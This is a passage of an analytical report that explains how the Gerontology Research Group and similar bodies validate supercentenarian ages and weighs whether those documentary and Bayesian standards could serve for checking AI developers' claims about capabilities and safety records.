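# Supercentenarian age validation as a model for verifying AI developers' capability and safety record claims

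## Two kinds of claim and who checks them

A supercentenarian is someone aged 110 or older. Few people reach that age, but many more claim to have done so or have relatives who claim it for them. Age validation is the practice of checking these claims against documents, and a validation is an organisation's decision that the evidence for a claim meets its published standard. The Gerontology Research Group (GRG), a non-profit, is one of the best-known organisations that do this work. It publishes a list of living people whose ages it accepts, which excludes unproven claims.

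Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems also make claims that outsiders find hard to check, about what a system can do, what it cannot do, and how rarely it has caused harm. The question is whether the GRG's way of checking ages could serve as a model for checking these claims. Parallels between the two fields are this report's inferences unless attributed to a named source.

### The Gerontology Research Group

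L. Stephen Coles and Steven Kaye, both physicians, founded the GRG in Los Angeles on 1 January 1990 to study ageing in general. The group's stated goal is still to slow ageing and eventually reverse it. Supercentenarians became part of this work as research subjects, and researchers have to verify their ages before they can learn why a few people live past 110.

Researchers, governments and hobbyists already kept their own records of very old people, but mostly kept them private. Coles thought a list "ought to be available online", as he put it in *Keeping Track of the Oldest People in the World*, Smithsonian magazine's 2014 profile of the group. Sources differ slightly on when the list went up. The profile suggests about 1999, but Coles wrote in a 2004 journal article that the group had updated the list weekly for six years, which puts the start in 1998. Guinness World Records' *Gerontology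 Research Group* dates the tracking itself to 1997.

Coles died in December 2014, aged 73, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *L. Stephen Coles* (2014) reported. Wacław Jan Kroczek in Warsaw and Robert Young in Atlanta now manage the supercentenarian work. Volunteers, whom the group calls correspondents, do most of the legwork. Coles counted 40 of them in *Secrets of the Oldest Old*. Gerontology Research Group's *Correspondents*, a partial list, names people for 36 countries and territories, who range from professors of demography to people with no academic title. A correspondent looks for claimants in one country or region, investigates, and sends an application to the administrators, who decide whether to accept it. They want documentary evidence: a record from around the time of birth, recent identification, and proof of any change of name.

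In 2014 the list of living supercentenarians usually held just over 70 names. By mid-November 2026 the Gerontology Research Group's *World Supercentenarian Rankings List* held 212. Some of that growth probably comes from adding people who were already supercentenarians but had not yet been listed, since 23 of the entries, all of them Japanese, carry dates from the same three days in October 2026. Each entry gives a date of birth, a birthplace, a last residence, the people or offices that validated the age, and usually the dates of application and acceptance. Ethel Caterham of the United Kingdom, the oldest person on the list, waited almost three years between application and acceptance. Laverne Dicks of Missouri had both on the day she turned 110, so somebody had presumably prepared her file in advance. The table does not include the supporting documents, so readers have to trust the validators.

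Volunteers cannot follow every lead. Somebody in Austin once emailed Coles to say that he had met a 108-year-old man at a Wal-Mart two years earlier, so the man must now be 110, and gave the store's address. Coles suspected that the true number of living supercentenarians was about double the number on his list. Some of the missing had never come to the group's notice or preferred their privacy, and others were probably as old as they said but came from places that kept few birth records. In 2014 the list had nobody from Africa on it. Such people are unvalidated, which means that nobody has shown their ages to be true under the standard, not that anybody has shown them to be false.

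### Who supplies Guinness World Records

For many years the GRG's public standing depended on its link with Guinness World Records. The Los Angeles Times (2005) described the group as a global authority that Guinness accepted. In 2018 Guinness credited Robert Young with the review that confirmed the age of Chiyo Miyako, then the oldest living person. Young was both Guinness's senior consultant for gerontology and a co-director of the GRG. The GRG says it has supplied Guinness for over 25 consecutive years. It is unclear when the arrangement began. The Gerontology Wiki, a fan site, puts it in 2000, but also quotes a student newspaper of June 2004 in which Coles said Guinness's recognition had come about a year earlier.

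Guinness now credits LongeviQuest, a rival to the GRG that dates its founding to 2022. Newman (2024), in *World's oldest man confirmed as Brazil's João Marinho Neto, aged 112*, attributed the confirmation to LongeviQuest, and Guinness World Records' *Oldest person living* listed it as the verifier of Caterham's age as of 1 April 2026. The GRG either has not updated its own publicity or does not accept the change, because Gerontology Research Group's *Robert D. Young* still lists Young as Guinness's senior gerontology consultant.

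The change matters because the two bodies, though they agree about Caterham, disagree about the oldest living man. Guinness World Records' *World's oldest men send birthday wishes to each other* (2026) lists Marinho Neto as the oldest, turning 114 on 5 October 2026, and Ken Weeks of Australia as second, turning 113 on the same day. On the GRG's list, Weeks is the oldest living man and Marinho Neto does not appear. The group gave a reason in May, writing in *Ilie Ciocan of Romania (1913-2026), potential World's Oldest Man, dies at 112* (2026) that it did not have enough documentation to validate the older claims then in circulation.

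Yet the Gerontology Research Group's website profile, *João Marinho Neto*, lists both organisations as validating him on 28 November 2024 and cites Guinness as the source. So Guinness relied on LongeviQuest, and the GRG seems to have relied on Guinness. Most likely, the GRG first took the decision on trust and later wanted papers of its own, though it may have just failed to keep its website consistent. None of this is evidence that Marinho Neto is younger than 114, but it does mean that describing a claim as "validated" is incomplete without naming who validated it.

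### What AI developers claim

In this report, a developer is an organisation that trains an AI system and decides how to release it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. These developers' main products are language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. Training produces a very large file of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model behaves. Some developers publish the weights, while others keep them on their own servers and let customers use the model only by sending requests and receiving answers.

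An evaluation is a test of such a system. The tester picks a set of tasks, decides what tools and how many attempts the model gets, runs the model, and scores the results by some rule. The tasks may measure a useful ability, like fixing faults in software, or a dangerous one, like helping a novice make a biological weapon. When a developer releases an important model, it usually publishes a system card (Google says "model card"), which describes the evaluations, the risks the developer found and the safeguards it added. The developer typically runs most of these evaluations itself and chooses which ones to publish.

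Developers make two kinds of claim in these documents and related announcements. A capability claim is about what a developer's system can or cannot do. A safety record claim is about how often its systems have caused or nearly caused harm, or how well its safeguards have worked.

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, makes both kinds of claim about one product. Its capability claim is that its cars can carry passengers through city traffic with nobody in the driver's seat. A sceptic can watch them do this on a street in San Francisco, but cannot see how often remote employees advise the cars. Its safety record claim is that the cars have had far fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities. Waymo keeps a running comparison on a public website, and in a 2025 journal article its researchers reported an 85% reduction in crashes with suspected serious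 injuries over 56.7 million miles. Watching the cars cannot settle this claim, because checking it takes a count of the crashes, a count of the miles and a fair figure for human drivers. American regulators require companies to report certain crashes, so outsiders can partly check the first count, but the mileage figure comes from Waymo.

Language models are a similar case, but outsiders can observe less. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by solving five of the six problems. Models have since gone far beyond this, but the announcements are still worth comparing because the claims were nearly identical and the checking was not. OpenAI had three former medallists grade its model's proofs, while Google DeepMind used the Olympiad's own coordinators.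 Both companies published the proofs, so any mathematician could confirm that they were correct, but readers had to rely on each company's word that its model had produced them unaided and within the time limit.

### Why people inflate claims

Fame is the simplest motive for a false age. Coles told Smithsonian magazine that people who are next in line for the title of world's oldest know it, and he blamed families more than the old people themselves. Money is another motive. A handful of Americans added years to pass as Civil War veterans and draw pensions, and some regions have advertised a surplus of centenarians to attract tourists. Governments have also exaggerated ages out of national pride. The Soviet Union credited people in the Caucasus, Stalin's birthplace, with lives of 140 or 150 years. For AI developers, the corresponding pressures are sales, investment and regulation. Customers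 compare models by their published scores, investors put up money based on what they expect the next model to do, and a clean safety record is a good argument against stricter rules.

Almost everyone who misstates an extreme age overstates it, but an AI developer may want a capability to look large to customers and small to regulators. Developers' own policies give them another reason to understate, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to stronger safeguards once a model passes certain thresholds of dangerous ability, and safeguards cost money and take time. Anyone checking AI claims therefore has to look for understatement as well as exaggeration, while the GRG deals almost entirely with exaggeration.

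Thomas Perls, who directs the New England Centenarian Study, told the same magazine that 98% of claimed ages over 115 are false. AAP FactCheck's *World's oldest person candidate hasn't aged well* quotes a study he co-wrote, which compared supercentenarian cases from the US Social Security Death Index with the GRG's validated list. The share that had been validated fell from about 35% at ages 110 to 111 to 2% by age 115. This low rate is weaker evidence of falsehood than it looks, because a true age also counts as a failure if it lacks papers or no volunteer investigated it. Even so, checks are needed to separate the few good claims from the rest. No comparable estimate exists for developers' claims, and there is no reason to assume that the proportion of false ones is nearly as high.

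### The argument to be tested

The case for borrowing the GRG's procedure runs as follows.

1. The GRG's procedure makes extraordinary claims of age trustworthy.
2. It does so by means of documentary standards, the refusal of unproven claims, and a public list of the accepted ones.
3. AI developers' claims resemble claims of extreme age in the respects that matter to such a procedure.
4. Therefore the GRG's procedure is a model for checking AI developers' claims.

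Premise 1 is an empirical claim, and whether it is true depends on how often the GRG accepts an age that later turns out to be wrong. The dispute over Marinho Neto does not refute it, since a body that withholds validation because documents are missing is acting as claimed in the premise.

Premise 2 is weaker than it seems. The GRG's standards, refusals and list may not be the main reason its validations are reliable. Many entries on the current list cite Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare as a source, and Japan has kept careful birth records for more than a century. Where no one kept such records, the GRG can do little except decline claims. On this view, the group's reliability depends largely on registrars and parish priests who recorded births long before anyone had a reason to lie about them, and a field without similar record-keepers could copy the whole procedure and gain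 much less from it.

That is why premise 3 is the hardest to defend. In an ordinary age claim, the claimant does not control the decisive record. A registry or church made it, usually has no interest in the outcome, and often still holds the original, so a family that alters its own copy risks exposure. There are exceptions. Coles described a case in which the government of Bolivia issued false papers to a man of 106, giving his age as 112. A checker who relies on official documents has little defence against the office that issues them. With AI, it is closer to normal for the record keeper to have an interest in the outcome. The developer runs most of the evaluations, stores the logs, hears about incidents first and has a large stake in how all of this looks. Outside assessors (people or bodies the developer does not employ) do examine some systems, but mostly with whatever access the developer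 agrees to give.

Capability claims often depend less on the developer's records than safety record claims do, because an assessor with access to a model can often make it attempt the task again. A safety record concerns past events, which, like a birth, cannot be repeated. A serious car crash usually leaves a police report and an insurance claim, but if a chatbot has helped somebody plan a crime, the only record may be a conversation log on the developer's own servers.

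## How a claim to have reached 110 is validated

Someone who lives to 110 in a country with good records usually appears in many documents, such as a birth registration or baptism record, several censuses, a pension file, an identity card, and perhaps records of a marriage and children. Different offices create these records over a century, mostly for reasons unrelated to longevity. Validating an age means finding enough of them and then ruling out the ways genuine records can together indicate a false age.

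### From application to listing

The GRG's procedure has five steps. Somebody applies, a researcher searches for documents, a correspondent checks them, the group accepts the claim or leaves it pending, and an accepted name goes on the list.

An application starts with what the claimant or the family remembers, which helps the researcher work out what records should exist. In LongeviQuest's *Was Delphia Welford 117 in 1992* (2026), a review of an old American case, the researchers first drew a family tree from the claim alone: a minister's daughter from Okolona, Mississippi, with a brother, a sister and a son born in about 1902. Only then did they search the census and other files for a match. In *Validation of Exceptional Longevity*, Robine and Allard describe similar groundwork for Jeanne Calment, the Frenchwoman who died in 1997 at 122, the greatest validated age. To validate her age,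 they used simple statements they could check, such as her godparents' names, her father's trade (shipbuilding) and her brother's age. A baptismal record that names a different godfather may belong to someone else.

The checking can depend on one volunteer. In the Gerontology Research Group (GRG)'s *Rosina Caulkett (1913-present) validation* (2024), the writer reports that the Londoner's age was "verified by myself and accepted by the GRG". The group's *List of validated supercentenarians in the United Kingdom* credits her validation to Oliver Trim alone, then a correspondent for the country, and shows 25 days between application and acceptance. Lindberg (2023), in the LongeviQuest article *The Importance of High Standards for Age Validation*, argues that more than one researcher should review each claim, to reduce bias. The GRG's administrators presumably do a second review, but the list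 gives only the result.

### The three proofs

Robert Young had a set of rules that he used on cases for the GRG, for Guinness and for the New England Centenarian Study. Young, Desjardins and colleagues (2011), in *Typologies of Extreme Longevity Myths*, wrote them down. This is also the study behind the validation rates quoted earlier. A claim to be 110 needs three basic proofs, and a claim to be 120 needs a good deal more:

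1. proof of birth;
2. proof of survival to 110, usually identification;
3. proof that the person in the birth record is the person in the identification.

A validator needs evidence that the person is still alive as well as proof of birth, because a register can list dead people as living. Sogen Kato of Japan was supposedly 111 when officials discovered that he had died in 1978, aged 79. His birth record may well have been accurate. In Greece, according to Young and colleagues, 300 of 500 supposedly living centenarians turned out to have died within the previous seven years. Relatives who want to keep drawing a pension have a reason not to report a death, and research into the birth will not expose them. Japanese local governments found their cases by visiting the people on the register.

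The third proof is linkage, which means showing that the record and the claim concern the same person. Longevity Blue Zone's *Age validation of centenarians* even defines validation as a whole as checking that a birth record belongs to a particular person. The usual error is to confuse namesakes. Researchers long considered Pierre Joubert of Quebec, who was thought to have lived 113 years, the only validated supercentenarian, until they realised that they had treated a father and son as one person. Some claimants deliberately take a relative's identity. Pearl Hackney, who claimed to be 117, was 93 and had taken the identity of an aunt with the same name, and Coles told Smithsonian magazine about a man in Turkey who posed as his dead brother, who was ten years older.

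All these cases involved a real birth and a real old person (or at least a real death), so a checker who looked only for those two things would have been satisfied. Young and colleagues therefore want the records to match on place of birth as well as name, and on the names of parents and siblings, or of a spouse and children. If doubt remains, they want further records of the person's age that do not derive from the same source.

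The GRG later described its standard differently, asking on its website for at least three documents, one each from early life, middle age and old age (Medford and Vaupel, 2019, *Human lifespan records are not remarkable but their durations are*). This version is easier to apply, and the added document from middle age can expose a person who changed their story halfway through life. But it does not mention linkage, so three documents that belong to two people could satisfy it, and its wording would not rule out Joubert's error.

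The GRG probably treats linkage as understood. A mid-life document often supplies it anyway, since a marriage record can connect a woman's maiden name to the name on her identity card. The European Supercentenarian Organisation, a partner of LongeviQuest, uses almost the same three categories but explicitly requires whoever submits the papers to write a summary that uses unique identifiers to show that they all concern one person. It has relaxed its rules on proof of survival because copies of recent identity cards have been harder to get since European privacy law became stricter in 2018. It now also accepts a thorough family tree together with press coverage in which the person has claimed the same age for several years. Press coverage is good evidence that somebody is alive, but the age it reports usually comes from the family.

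### Late papers and copies

Many true supercentenarians have no birth record because birth registration was not compulsory where they were born. Young and colleagues allow a substitute, such as a 1900 census entry that lists someone born in 1897 as three years old. Internationally, the substitute must date from within 20 years of the birth.

The limit exists to exclude documents issued late in life. In 2009 the BBC reported the supposed 129th birthday of Tuti Yusupova of Uzbekistan and mentioned a birth certificate, but the BBC's own footage showed that the certificate dated from 1997. Moloko Temo of South Africa, supposedly 134 when she died, had only an identity card from 1988. An official who issues such a card usually has to take the holder's word for the date of birth, so the card records only what she claimed at the time. An early record is better partly because a ten-year error would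 be obvious for a three-year-old but could go unnoticed for a sixty-year-old.

Early records can also correct an age upwards, although researchers rarely look for understated ages. Emma Isbell, an American who died in December 1969, gave her date of birth as October 1860, which would have made her 109. Lindberg points out that the 1860 census listed her as eight months old on 1 June of that year, so she had probably reached 110.

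The twenty-year limit is still rough, and it can fail in both directions. Frank Buckles, the last surviving American veteran of the First World War, told recruiters in 1917 that he was 21, when he was 16. His recruitment papers fall well within the limit, but anyone relying on them would have put his age at 115 when he was 110. The rule is less reliable in cases like his, where the motive to lie arose early in life rather than late.

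By contrast, the validation of Misao Okawa of Japan may have depended more on trust in the Japanese system than on the 20-year rule. She was at the top of the GRG's list in 2014 and died the next year at 117. Yasuyuki Gondo and colleagues, in a chapter of Maier, Jeune and Vaupel's *Exceptional Lifespans* (2021), looked for the family register into which she was born in 1898 and could not find it. They also checked lists of past pupils published by two old primary schools in the city where she grew up, and she was on neither. Their main evidence for her date of birth was a register that she set up as head of her own household in 1951, at 53. Clerks presumably copied the date from her husband's family register, and the GRG may have had papers that Gondo's team did not.

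This is also why Young and colleagues prefer originals to copies. According to her papers, Eva Jourdan of France was 112 when she died. Researchers found that she was 102 and that somebody had copied her birth year as 1880 instead of 1890. The mistake was honest, but a copy with an honest mistake looks just as official as the original. Five documents made after the mistake would all have agreed on the wrong year.

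### Life events and the rest of the family

A false date of birth tends to conflict with other dates in a person's life, so Young and colleagues compare the claimed date with marriage, schooling and the births of children. When Antisa Khvichava of Georgia celebrated what she said was her 130th birthday in 2010, her oldest son was 70, so she would have had him at 60. They concluded that she was probably 20 to 40 years younger than she claimed. Pawel Parniak, supposedly 116 when he died in 2006, had a mother born in 1875, who would have been about 14 at his birth. That is possible, but Young thought it much more likely that she was 19 and that Parniak had added about five years to his age to try to avoid military service in the Second World War.

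Validation requires judgement, because records can conflict even when a claim is true. Gondo began to investigate Jiroemon Kimura of Japan after meeting him at 111 and finding him suspiciously fit. The government registers gave Kimura's birthday as 19 April 1897, but his school's graduation list put it in March. The researchers decided that his parents had probably changed the date so that he could start school a year early and begin earning sooner. The one-month difference did not affect his claim to have reached 110, since he lived to 116. The school list otherwise supported the claim, as it showed that he had finished school in 1911.

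Checking life events is a good way to catch errors of decades but a poor way to catch errors of two or three years. To catch these smaller errors, validators use family reconstitution, in which they find the birth dates of the parents and every child and check whether the claimant fits among them. Their main concern is confusing the claimant with an older sibling who died. Parents often gave a new baby the name of a child who had died, so a researcher can easily mistake the first child's record for the claimant's because the name, parents and village all match.

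Mistaking a sibling's birth record for the claimant's can add years to the claimed age. Guinness long recognised Shigechiyo Izumi of Japan as the oldest man ever, at 120, but later research indicated that the birth record belonged to a brother or sister born 15 years earlier, whose name he had inherited, and that he was probably 105. Damiana Sette of Sardinia was credited with reaching 110 but had lived to 107. Decades earlier, a transcription of the records had replaced her details with those of a sister who died at two, a few months before Damiana was born.

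The family of Carl Mattsson, a Swede who died in 2019 aged 111, does fit his claimed age. His christening record gives his birthday as 9 March 1908, while his later papers give 7 March. Lindberg lists the whole family. The parents married in October 1906, one brother was born that December and another in July 1909, which leaves a natural gap for Carl. The only sibling to die in childhood was a girl born ten years after him, so he could not have acquired a dead older brother's record by mistake.

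The Gerontology Research Group (GRG) has used the same reasoning to reject a claim. Michael DeSantis of Pennsylvania, whose case was still pending, had claimed to be born on 26 May 1899, which would have made him a supercentenarian. Two researchers then found his older sister's birth record, dated 30 June 1899, and that date alone was enough to rule out his claim. The GRG announced that he had really been born on 26 March 1900 and had died at 109. That date is only 269 days after his sister's, so he must have been born some weeks early unless one of the two dates is slightly wrong.

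### Ethel Caterham's entry

Ethel Caterham, the oldest person on the GRG's list, was born Ethel May Collins in Hampshire on 21 August 1909. Her file should therefore contain a record of the Collins birth, recent identification in the name of Caterham, and evidence linking the two names, most obviously the record of her marriage to Norman Caterham on 18 February 1933. She was the second-youngest of eight children, so a full reconstitution of her family would list all eight births.

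All of these family details come from Gerontology Research Group's *Ethel Caterham*, a profile on the group's website. It names her parents, including her mother's maiden name, and credits Oliver Trim and Wacław Jan Kroczek with verifying the case, but it cites no birth, census or marriage record. The sources at the foot of the page are mostly posts about her birthdays. Gerontology Research Group's *Ethel Caterham, Doyenne of the UK, 115, recognized as the World’s Oldest*, published when she became the world's oldest person in 2025, repeats the verifiers' names and the validation date. It adds that the wedding took place in Salisbury Cathedral, but it also names no documents.

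The Gerontology Research Group normally announces a validation by giving details of the person's life without naming the documents they came from. It reported, for example, that Dolores Vazquez Diaz of Panama was baptised on 18 June 1911 and married in the same church in 1933. The group could hardly have known this unless somebody had seen a parish register or a family paper, but it did not say which. A determined reader could use such details to look for the records independently, but that would mean redoing the validation rather than inspecting the group's own work. For example, the 1911 census should list Ethel Caterham as a one-year-old in the Collins household.

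The dates on the list are even less informative. Caterham's application is dated 29 February 2020 and her acceptance 28 January 2023. About thirty other people on the UK list have the same application date, and many of them were dead by then, including Lottie Shaw, who died in 2005. It looks like the day somebody entered a batch of names. We can't tell from it when Caterham's family first contacted the group, if they did, or how long anyone spent on her case. Acceptance dates can mislead as well. The group announced the validation of Luella Sanford, a Canadian who died in 2000, with what it called a "retroactive date" in 2016.

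A dozen entries on the Gerontology Research Group's world list have the same date for application and acceptance, and in ten of them that date is the person's 110th birthday. The checking may still have taken longer than a day, because the group evidently can open a file early and wait. Annette LaBelle of Pennsylvania, for example, has an application date eleven months before her 110th birthday and an acceptance date one day after it. The same-day entries, such as Laverne Dicks's, probably came about in a similar way, but the listed dates are not enough to confirm it.

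Six entries on the world list include "family" or "the family" among the sources of validation, usually beside a correspondent's name. Relatives are the people most likely to have a marriage certificate, and they can properly supply it, but it would be a problem if they also helped to judge it. The column has one heading for both roles, so a reader cannot tell which the family played.

### The rules in general form

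None of the rules has to be about age. If "subject" stands for whatever a claim concerns, they can be put as follows:

1. Find a primary record, meaning one that somebody made at or near the event it describes.
2. Show that the claim was still true on the date claimed, since a true beginning proves nothing about what came later.
3. Establish linkage by showing that every record concerns the same subject, using details that another subject of the same name would not share.
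4. If the primary record is missing, accept a substitute only if somebody made it within a fixed time of the event, and preferably before anyone had a reason to falsify it.
5. Prefer the original of a record to a copy, because copying introduces errors that later copies repeat.
6. Compare the claim with other known events in the subject's history, and look for any that could not have happened if it were true.
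7. Identify the subject's close relatives, including those that no longer exist, and make sure that none of the records belongs to one of them.

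## The burden of proof and how it rises with the claim

Young and colleagues want proof "proportionate to the exceptionality of the age claim", so a validator needs more evidence for a greater age. Proof of birth and death may be enough for someone who died between 105 and 109. At 110 they also require linkage, and a claim to be 120 needs many different documents that agree, as Jeanne Calment's did.

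Cuba's 120 Club put forward Candelaria Rodríguez as the oldest person in the world at 125, citing a church register that gave her date of birth as 2 February 1885. Such a register would be excellent proof of birth for a claim to be 110, but Young and colleagues thought that a claim to be 125 also needed several kinds of corroboration. The register is equally reliable in both cases, but a claim to be 125 is much less likely to be true to begin with.

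### Claims in the US death index

To find out how much less likely, Young searched the Social Security Death Index, which covers about 95% of American deaths, for people who had died between 1980 and 2009 at an apparent age of 110 or more. He compared them with the GRG's list of validated ages. He used only the years of birth and death, because exact dates would have made the work too slow, so each row below covers two possible ages. For example, someone born in 1870 who died in 1981 could have been 110 or 111.

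| Apparent age at death | Validated by the GRG | Not validated | All claims | Share validated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110–111 | 219 | 391 | 610 | 35.9% |
| 111–112 | 109 | 263 | 372 | 29.3% |
| 112–113 | 63 | 194 | 257 | 24.5% |
| 113–114 | 27 | 163 | 190 | 14.2% |
| 114–115 | 16 | 206 | 222 | 7.2% |
| 115–116 | 3 | 50 | 53 | 5.7% |
| 116–117 to 118–119 | 2 | 108 | 110 | 1.8% |
| 119–120 and over | 0 | 109 | 109 | 0% |

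Fifty of these people had apparently died at 123 or older, which would have beaten Calment's record.

Mortality explains most of the pattern. Coles told Smithsonian magazine that a 110-year-old has about an even chance of reaching 111, and about the same chance of surviving each further year. True claims should therefore roughly halve from one row to the next, and the validated ones do: 219, 109, 63, 27, 16. The unvalidated ones fall much more slowly, from 391 to 263, 194 and 163, and then rise to 206, as one would expect if many of these people were younger than their recorded ages. A 90-year-old woman recorded as 112 is far more likely to reach "113" than a real 112-year-old, so false claims make up a growing share of the total as the claimed age rises.

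Belgian records follow the same pattern. Michel Poulain, one of Young's co-authors, found that administrative errors accounted for 1% of claims at age 100, 5% at 105, half at 110 and all at 115.

### How much evidence is enough

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, turns these figures into a burden of proof. The rule is simplest when written in odds. The odds that a claim is true given the evidence equal the odds before seeing the evidence (the prior odds) multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

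Suppose for now that every validated claim is true and every other claim is false. For claims to ages 110–111, the prior odds of truth are 219 to 391, or about 0.56 to 1. Someone who wants to be 95% sure needs final odds of 19 to 1, so the evidence must favour truth by 19 ÷ 0.56, or about 34 to 1. For claims to age 115 or older, the prior odds are 5 to 267, so the evidence must favour truth by about 1,015 to 1.

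Suppose nine out of ten true claimants could produce a certain set of documents. That set is good enough to support a claim to be 110 if only about 1 in 38 false claimants could produce it too. For a claim to be 115 or more, the figure has to be about 1 in 1,130. With evidence that is just good enough at 110, a claim to be 115 or more would have a 39% chance of being true.

The evidence has to be thirty times as strong, but this does not require thirty times as many documents, because likelihood ratios multiply when pieces of evidence are independent. Two independent pieces with ratios of 34 to 1 each have a combined ratio of 1,156 to 1, which is enough. If somebody copied one from the other, the second adds almost nothing. A few claimants meet the higher burden. In 2005 Guinness accepted that Maria Capovilla of Ecuador was 116, and other researchers who looked into the case tended to agree.

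The prior odds also depend on who makes the claim. Young and colleagues report a high validation rate in the New England Centenarian Study, whose subjects are mostly North Americans aged 107 to 110 who volunteered for genetics research. Guinness sees far more false claims because the people who approach it say they are near or beyond a record.

### Unvalidated claims that are true

The calculation counts a claim as true only if it is on the GRG's own list, so it counts true claims without papers as false. Young and colleagues are inconsistent about whether an unproven claim is false. They call the unvalidated share the rate of "invalid" claims and say that extreme ages without proof should be regarded as false, like the Loch Ness monster, but elsewhere they say that a missing birth record does not necessarily invalidate a claim. An editor deciding whether to print a story can reasonably treat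 an unproven age as false, but that assumption is not reasonable for a researcher estimating how many claims are false.

The error could be large at 110. If the GRG had missed half of the true cases in the death index, as Coles suspected it had among living supercentenarians, the prior odds at 110–111 would be 438 to 172, and the evidence needed would fall from 34 to 1 to about 7 to 1. Half is probably too high, since Coles was talking about the whole world and American records are better than most. Young and colleagues also argue that the group learns of nearly every American claim to an extreme age, though it may not find the documents for each one.

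Mortality rates set a minimum for the share of false claims at 115 and over. If all 610 claims at 110–111 were true and half of the survivors died each year, about 38 people in the index should have died at 115 or later. The index has 272, so on that assumption at least 234 of those claims must be false, whatever papers supported them. The evidence for any one claim at these ages would still have to favour truth by about 117 to 1. The share of false claims is therefore between 86% and 98%, and the evidence must favour truth by between 117 to 1 and 1,015 to 1.

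A validated claim can also be false. The one validated claim at 117–118 is probably that of Lucy Hannah, who died in Michigan in 1993 and whose accepted year of birth was 1875. Lindberg (2024), in *Previously validated (but later disputed) supercentenarian claims*, reports a 1943 marriage record for a Lucille Brown, born in 1895, whose parents had exactly the same names as Hannah's. If the two were the same woman, she died at 97 or 98. Reclassifying this one case as false raises the burden of proof at 115 and over from 1,015:1 to 1,273:1, so the exact figures are best treated as approximate.

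Organisations that validate ages distinguish "unvalidated" claims from "false" ones in their lists. The European Supercentenarian Organisation uses "unvalidated" for a case that it knows about but has not reviewed or accepted, and "debunked" for a claim that it has found to be wrong. The GRG likewise called Michael DeSantis's case pending until his sister's birth record ruled it out. Young and colleagues point out that a debunking is generally final, because one impossible date is enough to refute a claim, while new evidence can always undermine a validation.

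Johanna Adonis of South Africa turned 110 in August 2017 and died in 2019, aged 111. Four years after her death, Albano (2023), in *Johanna Adonis (1907-2019)*, announced that LongeviQuest had validated her age, and described her as the first validated and undisputed supercentenarian to have died in Africa. If the validation is right, she was a supercentenarian before anyone had validated her age.

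Missing records affect some groups more than others. Coles was certain that China had many supercentenarians, but he could confirm none because its government did not track births before the early 1900s. In India, the British began registering some births around 1903, especially those of eldest sons in landowning families. Women outnumber men among supercentenarians by about ten to one, so these registers favored the sex less likely to reach that age.

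### Who would fail a documentary standard for AI

A documentary standard for AI would also exclude some honest claimants, especially small developers, who would find it hardest to pay for the evidence. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models on 68 unsolved mathematical problems with a budget of $300 a problem, or up to $20,400 per model. That is a small expense for OpenAI but a noticeable one for a university group, and it covers only one benchmark in one subject.

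Developers that publish their models' weights have no log of what most users do, because other people run copies on their own machines. Such a developer could make a true claim about its safety record and be unable to document it. Its capability claims are easier to check than a closed competitor's, because anybody can download the model and test it. A standard that required the same documents for both kinds of claim would be unfair to open developers on safety records and would waste their main advantage on capability.

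When someone was born where registration was not compulsory, LongeviQuest favours accepting the claim if the available documents fit it, and noting the lower degree of certainty. The same approach could work for a small developer with few records. But a developer decides what to log, whereas people born in 1907 had no say in whether the state registered births. A lower certainty grade is fair to a developer that could not have kept the records, but giving the same grade to one that could have kept them would weaken its incentive to do so. Open developers are harder to grade because they chose to give up the logs, but usually for reasons other than avoiding verification.

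### When the prior moves

Requiring stronger proof for more extreme ages works because human mortality changes slowly. Calment's record has stood since 1997, so a claim to have beaten it is very probably false, and the same will be true next year. AI records are broken often, so the fact that a claim would break one is only weak evidence of whether it is true, and a prior based on past performance can be badly out of date within months.

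Mathematics is the clearest example. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* estimated that notable conjectures have a half-life of about 100 years, based on conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and data last updated in 2020. At that rate, about a third of 1% of open problems would be resolved in six months. In early December 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months. That rate is about ninety times higher, though the comparison is rough because the two lists differ.

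Experts' sense of what was plausible was no more reliable. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. One concerned the Riemann hypothesis, the claim that a certain function's important zeros, which govern how regularly prime numbers are spaced, all lie on a single line. Mathematicians had previously excluded such zeros only from a thin sliver of the strip around that line, and the new proof excluded them from a quarter of the strip. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens wrote that he had thought such a result "complete science fiction". Anyone who doubted the October result because it surprised Santens would have been wrong. What counted as surprising changed again about six weeks later, on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the whole hypothesis.

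djbinder counted problems, however, while the death index counts claims. A closer equivalent would be the share of announced proofs that hold up. Four days after OpenAI's release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, reported that OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and that 14 others had needed repairs. If one failed proof meant one failed problem and no others failed, the odds in favour of a given result would be 123 to 1, and a reader who wanted to be 95% sure would need no further evidence. Four days is a short time in which to find mistakes in 722 papers, though 42% of the results came with proofs that a computer can check, and for these the prior hardly matters. Even if a third of the results had failed, the necessary evidence would have been under 10 to 1. Treating these announcements like claims to be 115 would have been a serious mistake.

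Inferring from this good record that other claims are reliable would be just as much of a mistake. OpenAI published the proofs, so errors were easy to find, and it had every reason to expect people to look for them. When a company states how often its safeguards fail, it provides no evidence that outsiders can check as easily.

AI also has no equivalent of the death index, which includes people whose families never claimed they were unusually old. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao on the usual evidence of what AI can do in mathematics: "Successes are announced and failures are not." When Adamczewski and Bloom fixed the problems in advance, the best of their five models, GPT-6 Astra, solved 3% and the others solved none. OpenAI, which disclosed how many problems it had tried in October, got results on 372 of about 4,000, or 9%. An earlier announcement gave a rate of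 45%. These figures don't contradict one another, because the models and problems differed. But an assessor who needed a prior could defend any of them, and the choice would change the burden of proof by a factor of more than twenty.

By contrast, a claim that a new model *cannot* do something becomes less likely to be true as models improve. A developer should therefore need more evidence each year to show that its latest model could not, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon. The GRG does not have this problem, because a person's date of birth does not change.

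### Setting the burden by the cost of error

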